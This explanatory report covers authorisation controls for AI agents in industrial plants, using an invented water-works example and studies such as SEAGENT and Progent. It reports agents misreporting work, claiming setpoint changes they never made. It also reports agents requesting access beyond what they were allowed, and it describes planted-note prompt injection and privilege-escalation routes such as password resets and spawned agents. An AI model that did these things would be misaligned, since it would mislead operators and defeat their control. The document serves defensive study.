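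Better models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) cites a test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time and the 15 flagship models 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. An owner who chooses a cheap model because the agent runs every five minutes may get one that is easier to fool.

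### Permissions that grow, go stale or spread

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of access that an agent's task doesn't require. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute it to broad grants, configuration errors and roles that agents inherit unintentionally. At the water works, the dosing agent might start with access to 3 points in January. In March an engineer adds two flushing valves to deal with a leak, and in June someone puts the agent in the operators' group to cover a holiday weekend. Each change solves a problem, but unless somebody reverses them, by July the agent can change any setpoint. The agencies advise withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends and auditing regularly for drift.

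An approval can also remain in effect after the reason for it is gone. If software checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision for as long as the agent runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published security advisories about three deployed agent products. In 5 of them, an approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. Shorter expiry times would help only with the first group.

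Suppose the operator approves a setpoint of 1.4 at 2 p.m. because a storm has muddied the reservoir, but the agent doesn't send the command until 2:40, by which time the water has cleared. The gateway should check at 2:40 that the approval is still active, that it is for 1.4, and that the water is still muddy. Owners can't rely on the agent to make these checks. When Santos-Grueiro tested five models, timely notice of a change stopped nearly all unauthorised actions by three of them. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking.

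Checking each new request doesn't stop work already under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that withdrawing a permission also interrupt running tasks, and warns of "orphaned" agents that keep working after someone shuts down their supervisor. An operator who turns off the orchestrator at the water works may therefore need a separate way to stop the dosing agent.

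Trust between agents spreads the damage further. If agent A fully trusts agent B, an intruder who takes over B can influence A as well. *Risks and Controls* adds that language models are especially susceptible, because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. Damage can also spread without an intruder. In one of the agencies' scenarios, overloaded agents start producing false information, and downstream agents accept it.

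### An identity for each agent

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity. The agent signs its requests with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature with the matching public key. The registry of approved agents records each one's key and roles. Like a separate account, a separate key lets the owners trace and disable one agent without affecting the others. For an old PLC, the gateway would check the signatures.

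Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, as just-in-time access does for a contractor's account. The agencies also recommend requiring fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, checking every request at a policy decision point, and using attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code.

These measures work well against stolen keys and impostors but do much less against a confused deputy, such as the maintenance agent in the invented example. The misleading note changed only what the agent asked for, and the agent was still on the registry, signing with its own key and running unmodified code.

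Owners also can't assume that a product includes such controls. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined three widely used toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none limits by default what authority one agent passes to another. In their simulation, a hijacked sub-agent with a shared, broad credential could reach all 8,100 actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when its credential covered only its task. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, but Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, found a similar weakness in an overlapping set of toolkits. Those toolkits restrict which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, check whether the values it sends are allowed. An agent with a "set chlorine" tool could therefore send 12 instead of 1.2 if nothing else limited the value.

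### Orchestrator, reader and actuator

To separate duties, the agencies suggest defining roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They don't spell out what each may do, but at the water works a reasonable division would be:

| Role | Job | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Starts tasks from a fixed list | No notes, sensors or equipment |
| Reader | Reads maintenance notes and the archive | Read only |
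| Actuator | Requests a new dose | Can write one setpoint; accepts only a number and a work-order code |

The contractor's false note now reaches only the reader, which can't write a setpoint. The narrow message format matters as much as the separate accounts, because a reader that could send the actuator free text might pass on the attacker's instructions word for word.

The reader agent can still pass on a false number. Suppose the note leads it to treat the chlorine sensor as reading 0.4 too high. The true level is 1.0, but the reader agent reports 0.6, and the actuator raises the dose. Both agents have kept to their roles. The range limit caps the setpoint at 1.5, but the water still gets chlorine it didn't need.

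*Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) proposes attaching a tamper-proof record to important data, showing where the data came from and what changed it. The gateway could then refuse a chlorine level that another agent had altered. An easier solution for this value is to have the PLC compare the reader's number with the sensor reading it already has. Neither method would detect a faulty sensor.

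The roles also depend on who assigns them. Read literally, the agencies' ban on agents changing their own privileges leaves gaps. If the orchestrator resets an engineer's password, it hasn't changed its own privileges, but it can now log in as the engineer. *Risks and Controls* describes another way around the ban, in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a second agent that has it. The owners should therefore bar agents from any action that would let them use a permission nobody gave them, including resetting passwords and creating accounts. An agent that needs helpers can choose from a list that people have approved.

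### Agents that make the same mistake

The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The value of the extra agents depends on whether they make different mistakes. If three agents are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only 0.1% of cases.

Copies of one model don't make errors independently. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well language models interpret a teammate. Three copies of a Claude model were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence would predict. Those multiples would raise the example's 0.1% to between 0.5% and 1.9%, though the figures for plant data could be quite different. Mixing models removed some of the overlap, but all of them still got hard cases wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found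 that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the three best models on the market may be less independent than they seem.

Bad data causes a similar problem. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, modelled nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten a shared failure raises that to 80%. If the votes are otherwise independent, the majority's error rate is:

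- without shared failures: about 2%
- with them: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% ≈ 11.6%

Adding more agents would hardly help, because almost all the remaining errors come from the shared failures.

A plant might ask its operator to review only the decisions on which the agents disagree. In Krishnamaneni's model, checking close votes reduced the error to 7.9%, compared with 9.1% when the same number of decisions were checked at random. But when the shared failure made each agent wrong 90% of the time, the error was lower with random checks (9.4%) than with checks of close votes (10.0%), because the agents mostly agreed on the wrong answer and fewer wrong decisions produced a close vote. At the water works, a failing chlorine sensor could mislead every agent at once, so the operator should also check some unanimous decisions by testing a water sample by hand.

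### When approval becomes routine

The agencies want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise, a note that leads the agent to lower the dose might also lead it to classify the change as routine. Their examples of actions that need approval include system resets, which are the main thing Le and Stadler's intrusion-response agent does. A plant that followed this advice would lose much of that agent's speed.

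Approval also stops fewer overreaching actions than owners might hope. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed every action one at a time still allowed 40% of the overreaching actions. The share drops to about 32% without one of them, a harmless-looking phone call to an airport.

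Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful. A second group set standing rules first and saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group alone, which makes the comparison less reliable. The participants also had nothing at stake and weren't trained operators, but they spent only about 11 minutes on the study, so they had little time to tire of the prompts.

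People who use agents at work do get tired of approval prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites more encouraging data from Anthropic, whose experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. That kind of supervision could work for a slow process such as filling a tank, where an operator has time to interrupt.

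Better approval prompts should help. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user can undo an action. An operator can judge "Raise chlorine from 1.0 to 1.4 over 40 minutes; treated water can't be recalled" much more easily than "Write 1.4 to register 40012". The system should refuse outright any action that nobody should ever approve. A rule that blocks setpoints above 2.0 stays equally effective however many requests it handles.

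### Low-risk tasks and the agents already in plants

In their introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Cybersecurity Dive quoted this advice, but CISA (2026) left it out of its announcement, which mentions only that agents shouldn't have broad or unrestricted access. In their conclusion, the agencies give the softer advice to begin with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. Their approval rules for high-stakes actions would also be pointless if agents never took any. The guidance is therefore best read as limiting agents to low-risk work until security practices and standards mature.

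Some industrial products already go further. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research company, counted 29 industrial agent products at the Hannover trade fair, 72% of them on sale. Beckhoff, a German automation company, demonstrated one in which an engineer types a command and a language model controls the machine's movements. Dell also showed a system from a working brewery in Colorado, where a language model monitors centrifuge data and can trigger small adjustments through the supervisory system. A Dell representative gave the example of letting the AI change a value by 10% and involving a person in any larger change.

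A 10% limit also needs a fixed range. If the limit applies to each change separately, an agent that starts at a chlorine setpoint of 1.0 can pass 2.0 on its eighth increase, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.14.

The agencies suggest classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the same permission can be low-risk in one plant and not in another. If the brewery's agent makes a bad adjustment, the company can probably throw the beer away, but a waterworks can't recall water that people have drunk. Its owners would do better to follow the stricter advice for now and let a language-model agent recommend a dose but not set it. The reinforcement-learning system at Yokkaichi falls outside the guidance's main focus, and its almost a year of operation is better evidence that it can do its narrow task than any trade-fair demonstration.

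Many suppliers still do not offer autonomous control. Emerson's product page *Ovation AI Agents* advertises "guided action" that keeps operators in charge at power and water plants. IoT Analytics reports that human approval remains a core requirement in industry and that systems of several coordinated agents are rare, so the quality of that approval matters more than the agencies' advice on agents that check each other. Honeywell's June 2026 press release promotes its new control-room agents partly as a way for less experienced operators to run plants. Those operators may be the least able to recognise a bad recommendation, so a plant that hires them because it has agents should have them work out some decisions themselves before they see the agent's answer.

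## Software that enforces access rules on AI agents

An operator can't check hundreds of requests a day, so software has to approve or reject most of them. Since 2025, several research groups have built software that sits between an agent and its tools, which are the functions the agent uses to read data or act. The software checks each tool call against written rules.

The access check runs outside the model because the model's answers vary and an attacker can influence them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that if a check refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1%. A written rule produces the same result for the same request, however persuasive the text the agent has just read. Writing these rules is difficult, though, because an agent's task can change from one request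 to the next.

### A policy for the water works

An access policy can be written as a function with four inputs and three possible answers:

policy(identity, action, target, conditions) = allow, deny or ask

The target is what the request would read or change, and conditions are facts such as the requested value or the time since the last change. "Ask" sends the request to a person.

Suppose the water works divides its dosing agent into three. A data reader summarises the archive, a dose adviser turns the summary into a recommended dose, and a dose actuator sends the dose to the gateway in front of the PLC. This is a complete policy for the three of them (the staff have their own rules):

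| Rule | Identity | Action | Target | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | data-reader | Read | Copied archive | None | Allow |
| 2 | data-reader | Write | Summary | Numbers only | Allow |
| 3 | dose-adviser | Read | Summary | None | Allow |
| 4 | dose-adviser | Write | Recommendation | One number | Allow |
| 5 | dose-actuator | Read | Recommendation | None | Allow |
| 6 | dose-actuator | Write | Chlorine setpoint | 0.8 to 1.5; change of 0.05 or less; 5 minutes since last change | Allow |
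| 7 | dose-actuator | Write | Chlorine setpoint | 0.8 to 1.5; change above 0.05; 5 minutes since last change | Ask the operator |
| 8 | Any of the three | Load | PLC logic | None | Deny |
| 9 | Any of the three | Edit | This policy | None | Deny |
| 10 | Any of the three | Anything else | Anything else | None | Deny |

Rules 8 and 9 override all the others, and rule 10 applies when no other rule does.

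First, the data reader requests the last hour of chlorine levels, and rule 1 allows it. Next, the actuator requests a setpoint of 1.04. The current setpoint is 1.00 and last changed six minutes ago, so rule 6 allows the change. A request for 1.2 would go to the operator under rule 7, and a request for 12 would fail under rule 10. The gateway has to get the current setpoint and the time of its last change from its own records. If the actuator supplied them, it could report a setpoint of 1.45 and get 1.5 approved as a small change.

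The dose adviser then concludes that the pump responds too slowly and tries to load new PLC logic. Rule 8 denies the request. Rule 10 would have denied it too, but rule 8 would still block it if someone later added a broad rule letting the adviser write anywhere in the dosing zone. The plant can still use the adviser's idea if an engineer reviews it. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a PLC programming assistant with four levels of access, from advice only to deployment. An engineer must confirm any code before it goes to the PLC.

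Finally, the actuator requests an increase in the upper limit in rule 6 from 1.5 to 1.8 because a storm has muddied the reservoir. Rule 9 denies this. The request may be sensible, but if the rule's outcome were "ask", an operator in a hurry could approve a higher limit that stayed in place all year. The operator can instead raise the dose herself during the storm and leave the limit for an administrator to review.

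### How SEAGENT judges a call

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, a research system that also takes account of where the information behind a request came from. The paper's formal model contains users, agents, tools and databases. Agents receive users' queries, tool results and text from databases, and they can call tools or send messages to other agents. A round starts with a user's query and ends when no agent has more calls to make.

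For each query, the model assumes a minimal set of actions that would fulfil it. Privilege escalation means taking any action outside that set:

action taken ∉ actions the query needs

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, so SEAGENT can't check it directly. Instead, it builds a graph during each round of how information passes from one component to another, and looks for suspicious paths.

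SEAGENT uses labels to recognise those paths. A tool's labels show whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. They also show whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents and databases are labelled for trustworthiness too. Basing rules on such labels instead of named accounts is called attribute-based access control, and it lets the existing rules cover a new tool as soon as someone labels it.

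SEAGENT is also a form of mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every component. The usual alternative lets the owner of a resource, such as a shared folder, decide who may open it. Under mandatory control, an agent can't pass a permission to another agent that the rules exclude.

One of the test cases involves a smart lock. A user installs a web-search agent from an unverified source, and its hidden instructions tell it to ask the household's lock agent to open the front door. This makes the lock agent a confused deputy. By the time it tries to act, the graph contains this path:

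search agent → lock agent → unlock door

SEAGENT holds the call and checks its rules from most to least specific until one matches. One rule denies any action above low sensitivity if an untrusted agent prompted it through another agent. The search agent is labeled "unfiltered" and unlocking a door is labeled "high" sensitivity, so the door stays locked.

SEAGENT allows any call that no rule matches, which would be dangerous at the water works. The rules in the test concern information from untrusted sources and personal data sent by email, so none would match if the dose adviser tried to load PLC logic because of its own faulty reasoning. Ji and colleagues assume that trusted agents overreach only when an attacker's text prompts them to.

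The rules have other gaps that a plant would need to close. The rule against instructions planted in tool results covers only external sources, so it might miss a contractor's note on the plant's own server. In the published pseudocode, a wildcard in a rule matches exactly one component, so an instruction that passed through two trusted agents on its way to a tool could escape the rule that protected the lock. FORGE, the system described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), can express rules about chains of any length.

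SEAGENT can also ask the user, who may refuse, allow the action once or always allow that pattern. Choosing "always" adds a permanent rule, so a person answering a prompt can change the policy without reviewing it. At the water works, an operator's approval should apply only once.

### What the SEAGENT tests found

Ji and colleagues tested SEAGENT against planted instructions on two sets of tasks. In AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, workplace chat and office work, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0% of the time against one protected by SEAGENT. The second set, InjecAgent, includes some tools that control physical devices, such as door locks. When the attacker's text came from a database, attempts to cause physical harm succeeded 80% of the time without SEAGENT and 0% with it.

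The zeros depend on correct labels. A language model proposed the labels, and people corrected them. The model's labels matched the corrected ones well overall but less well on sensitivity, with an agreement score of 0.77 out of 1. For example, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate. With the lower label, the rule against planted instructions would not have covered that tool. Ji and colleagues also had no large set of tests for attacks between agents, so their evidence on those attacks comes from case studies such as the smart lock.

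The test of ordinary work used a different set of tasks, API-Bank, which has 52 tools. SEAGENT's calls were correct somewhat more often than the unprotected agent's on tasks that used one tool or at least three, but less often on tasks that used two (71% against 79%). SEAGENT blocked two legitimate tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before entering health information or booking an appointment.

SEAGENT clears the agents' working memory after each round, and a separate model picks which past information to restore. With that component on, correctness on two-tool tasks was 50%, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the overall drop, from 73% to 68%, modest, but a plant agent that often combines two tools might do considerably worse. They don't report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks SEAGENT completed, though its rules could block legitimate ones, such as paying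 a bill that arrived by email.

The rule check took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average, though Ji and colleagues measured this with simulated tools and without enforcing the rules. The memory component added more delay, raising the total time for short tasks with one or two tools from under 2 seconds to nearly 6. Either delay is acceptable for a dose that changes every five minutes.

### Progent's rules about values

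Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the content of each call instead of its history. Its rules name a tool and set conditions on the values an agent sends to it, much like rule 6 at the water works. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can propose changes to them as the agent learns more. To stop an attacker from using those changes to gain access, Progent passes each one to a solver, a program that works out whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically; otherwise, it needs approval.

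For example, changing the dose range from 0.8–1.5 to 0.9–1.2 only removes options, so it needs no approval. Changing it to 1.0–1.6 instead needs approval, even though the new range is narrower, because the agent could then request a dose of 1.55. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink.

| | SEAGENT | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules examine | The path information took, and the labels along it | The tool and the values sent to it |
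| If no rule matches | Allow | Block |
| Who writes the rules | People, in advance | A model for each task, with optional fixed rules from people |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 39.1% without it, 0% with it | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it |
| Ordinary tasks | Mixed; a large drop in two-tool tasks with memory on | About as many completed as without it |
| Delay | 3 to 6 milliseconds per check on average | Not part of the main evaluation |

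Progent's 1.0% comes from a deliberately hard test, in which the software approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. On a second set of tests, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones in name and description.

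*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text may lead it to relax them. The solver detects when a change would relax the rules, but somebody still has to refuse it. Shi and colleagues also say that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. For example, it wouldn't stop the maintenance agent from acting on a false note and holding the chlorine dose at 0.8 for three days. SEAGENT could block that command by tracing it back to the note, if someone had labelled the notes as untrusted and written a rule that covered them. A plant would benefit from using both kinds of rule and blocking by default, as Progent does.

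Neither kind helps if an action bypasses the check. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect, and tests which of them a given control can detect. For example, the version of Progent that runs as a separate server is easy to install but can't check tools built into the agent.

These checks don't always reduce performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks on an agent's calls can raise the share of tasks it completes, by stopping mistakes that would make a task unrecoverable.

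### When a plant can prove that a right won't leak

Progent's solver compares two lists of rules. It is harder to determine whether any series of permitted steps could give an agent a right it lacks, as when the orchestrator reached an engineer's account through the help desk. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no procedure can decide this for every access system.

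Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman represented a system as a table with a row for each account, a column for each thing it might use, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands check whether certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. They showed that the table can imitate any computer program, with the rows serving as the program's memory and the rights as the symbols stored there. They could arrange the commands so that a particular right leaked if and only if the program stopped. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so no procedure can determine, for every access system, whether a right will leak.

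The result concerns all possible systems at once, but many particular systems are easy to analyse. Parisel (2026) notes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that the difficulty arises when nothing restricts the system. The imitation needs unlimited memory, so it requires commands that can keep creating new rows.

Suppose the water works has 6 accounts, 5 targets and 3 kinds of right, and no command can create more. The table then has 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 possible entries. If commands can only add rights, an engineer can apply every permitted grant repeatedly until the table stops changing. Each round before then adds at least one entry, so the table stops changing after at most 90 rounds. The final table shows every right that could ever leak. If commands can also remove rights, the number of possible tables is still finite, so the engineer can still check every table the commands can produce,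 though this may take far longer.

If an agent can create other agents and give them permissions, the table can again gain rows without limit, which is another reason to make agents choose their helpers from a fixed list. The water works policy is easier still to analyse, because rule 9 stops all three agents from changing any right. But the proof covers only the commands in the table, so a stolen password or a flaw in the gateway's software could still give an agent more access than the table shows.

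### Whether fewer permissions mean less discretion

Parisel argues that least privilege isn't enough for AI agents, because it is applied to each agent separately while agents can combine their permissions. He proposes "least autonomy", which also counts what an agent could achieve by influencing others. In his graph, an arrow runs from one agent to another if their combined reach meets a threshold that the owner chooses, and if either the first can write something that the second reads or the two can communicate directly. An agent's effective autonomy is everything that it, or any agent it can reach along the arrows, can do.

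With the threshold at zero, the water works has this chain:

data-reader → dose-adviser → dose-actuator

The data reader's effective autonomy includes changing the dose, because its summary can mislead the other two agents. Parisel's conditions would require the owners to approve each arrow explicitly, cap each agent's effective reach and forbid certain combinations, such as an agent influencing the one that approves its access.

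The way Parisel measures reach suits offices better than plants. The distance between two different resources depends on where they sit in the organisation:

distance = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2 × depth + 1)

Depth is the level of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and the factor ranges from 1 to 2. If the company is level 0, the plant level 1 and the dosing zone level 2, any two resources in the dosing zone are at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06, apart. Parisel's example uses a threshold of about 0.22, which would remove the chain from the data reader to the pump from the graph if everything the three agents use is in the dosing zone. The distance between reading the chlorine setpoint and changing it is zero, because both involve the same resource. Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out time, physical safety and the severity of an operation. A plant could use his graph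 but would have to replace the distances with estimates of physical harm.

His definition also differs from the ordinary sense of discretion, which is how much an agent decides for itself. Under rule 6, with the setpoint at 1.00, the actuator can choose any of 11 values from 0.95 to 1.05 in steps of 0.01. If the gateway required the actuator's request to match the adviser's recommendation, the actuator would have only one choice. Its list of permitted actions and targets would not change, but most of the discretion would have moved to the adviser.

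An agent can make its own decisions within the limits of its permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, write that how much access an agent needs depends partly on the plan it chooses. If chlorine is low at the far end of the town, an agent could raise the dose or flush the pipes. Owners who grant both permissions let the agent choose. If they want an operator to choose, they should grant one permission and require approval for the other.

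### Tests on industrial equipment

Most tests of SEAGENT and Progent involved office tasks such as emails and bank transfers. A rule can often allow or block an email based on its recipient and contents, but the effect of a valve command depends on the state of the process. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn access to a real PLC into lasting physical effects, notes that a valid command may achieve nothing because the control logic overwrites it. A normally harmless command can also overflow a nearly full tank, so rules for a plant need conditions based on live measurements.

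In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested language-model agents on a real plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. Every command to the equipment went through one piece of software, which checked the requested setpoint against a list and then against the permitted range. It next checked whether a person had recently made a change, and finally applied limits on the size of each change, the total change and the time between changes. The software then wrote the value, read it back and recorded the command.

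In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands to this software, which refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 tried to change a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to use, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Despite these refusals, the agents brought the temperature or humidity into the target range in 12 of the 14 runs.

Joo and Kim probably increased the number of refusals by telling the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could change. Even so, the agents overreached without being attacked, which is evidence against SEAGENT's assumption that trusted agents overreach only under attack. In 11 of the 15 cases, they tried to adjust the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation recommends changing together with the one they were allowed to use. An agent that knows a plant well may have good reasons to request access it doesn't have,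 which is another argument for blocking by default.

In at least 4 of the 14 runs, the agents also reported changes they hadn't made. One agent sent no commands for more than three hours while reporting five setpoint changes, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed the new values. An operator who relied on the agent's account would have been badly misled, so operators need the record from the software that enforces the rules.

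Software can simulate a command's later effects before allowing it, which a check of the command against fixed limits can't do. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tried this on a simulated distillation column. A language model proposed new purity targets every five minutes, and ordinary controllers carried them out. Before accepting a proposal, a checking program copied the simulation, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and tested the outcome against nine limits. If the proposal broke any of them, the program kept the last targets it had accepted.

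The checks considerably reduced the worst errors, and Rosenthal counts 318 actively harmful proposals that they corrected. But 534 of the 590 interventions in the main series occurred because the column's normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a well-behaved agent couldn't operate. The owners of a real plant would have to leave some room between the target and the limit, or operators would soon want to switch the checks off.

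Rosenthal's forecasts were also unusually accurate because the program predicted a simulation using a copy of the same simulation. The copy lacked only the future changes in the incoming material. A real plant's simulator is an approximation, so forecast errors could lead the program to approve a harmful command or block a safe one.

The agent did best at moving the column to a new target, where its accumulated error was roughly a third of a standard controller's. When the incoming material changed, its error was about ten times the standard controller's. An access policy could therefore let the agent propose new targets while the standard controller handles disturbances.

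Laboratories have put similar checks in front of other equipment. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent runs a machine that deposits thin coatings, and the machine's own control software enforces the limits. That software has no model of the coating process, so it can protect the machine but can't ensure a good coating. Its developers haven't tested it against deliberate attempts to break it. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a separate gate between an agent and a physics experiment, designed for an agent that may make mistakes or read hostile text.

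For now, a plant would probably have to build much of this itself. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the closest systems in commercial use are the access services of large cloud providers. Amazon's, for example, can restrict which groups of actions an agent may use. This could stop the dose actuator from loading PLC logic, but the limit of 1.5 on the chlorine setpoint would still have to be in the gateway or the PLC.
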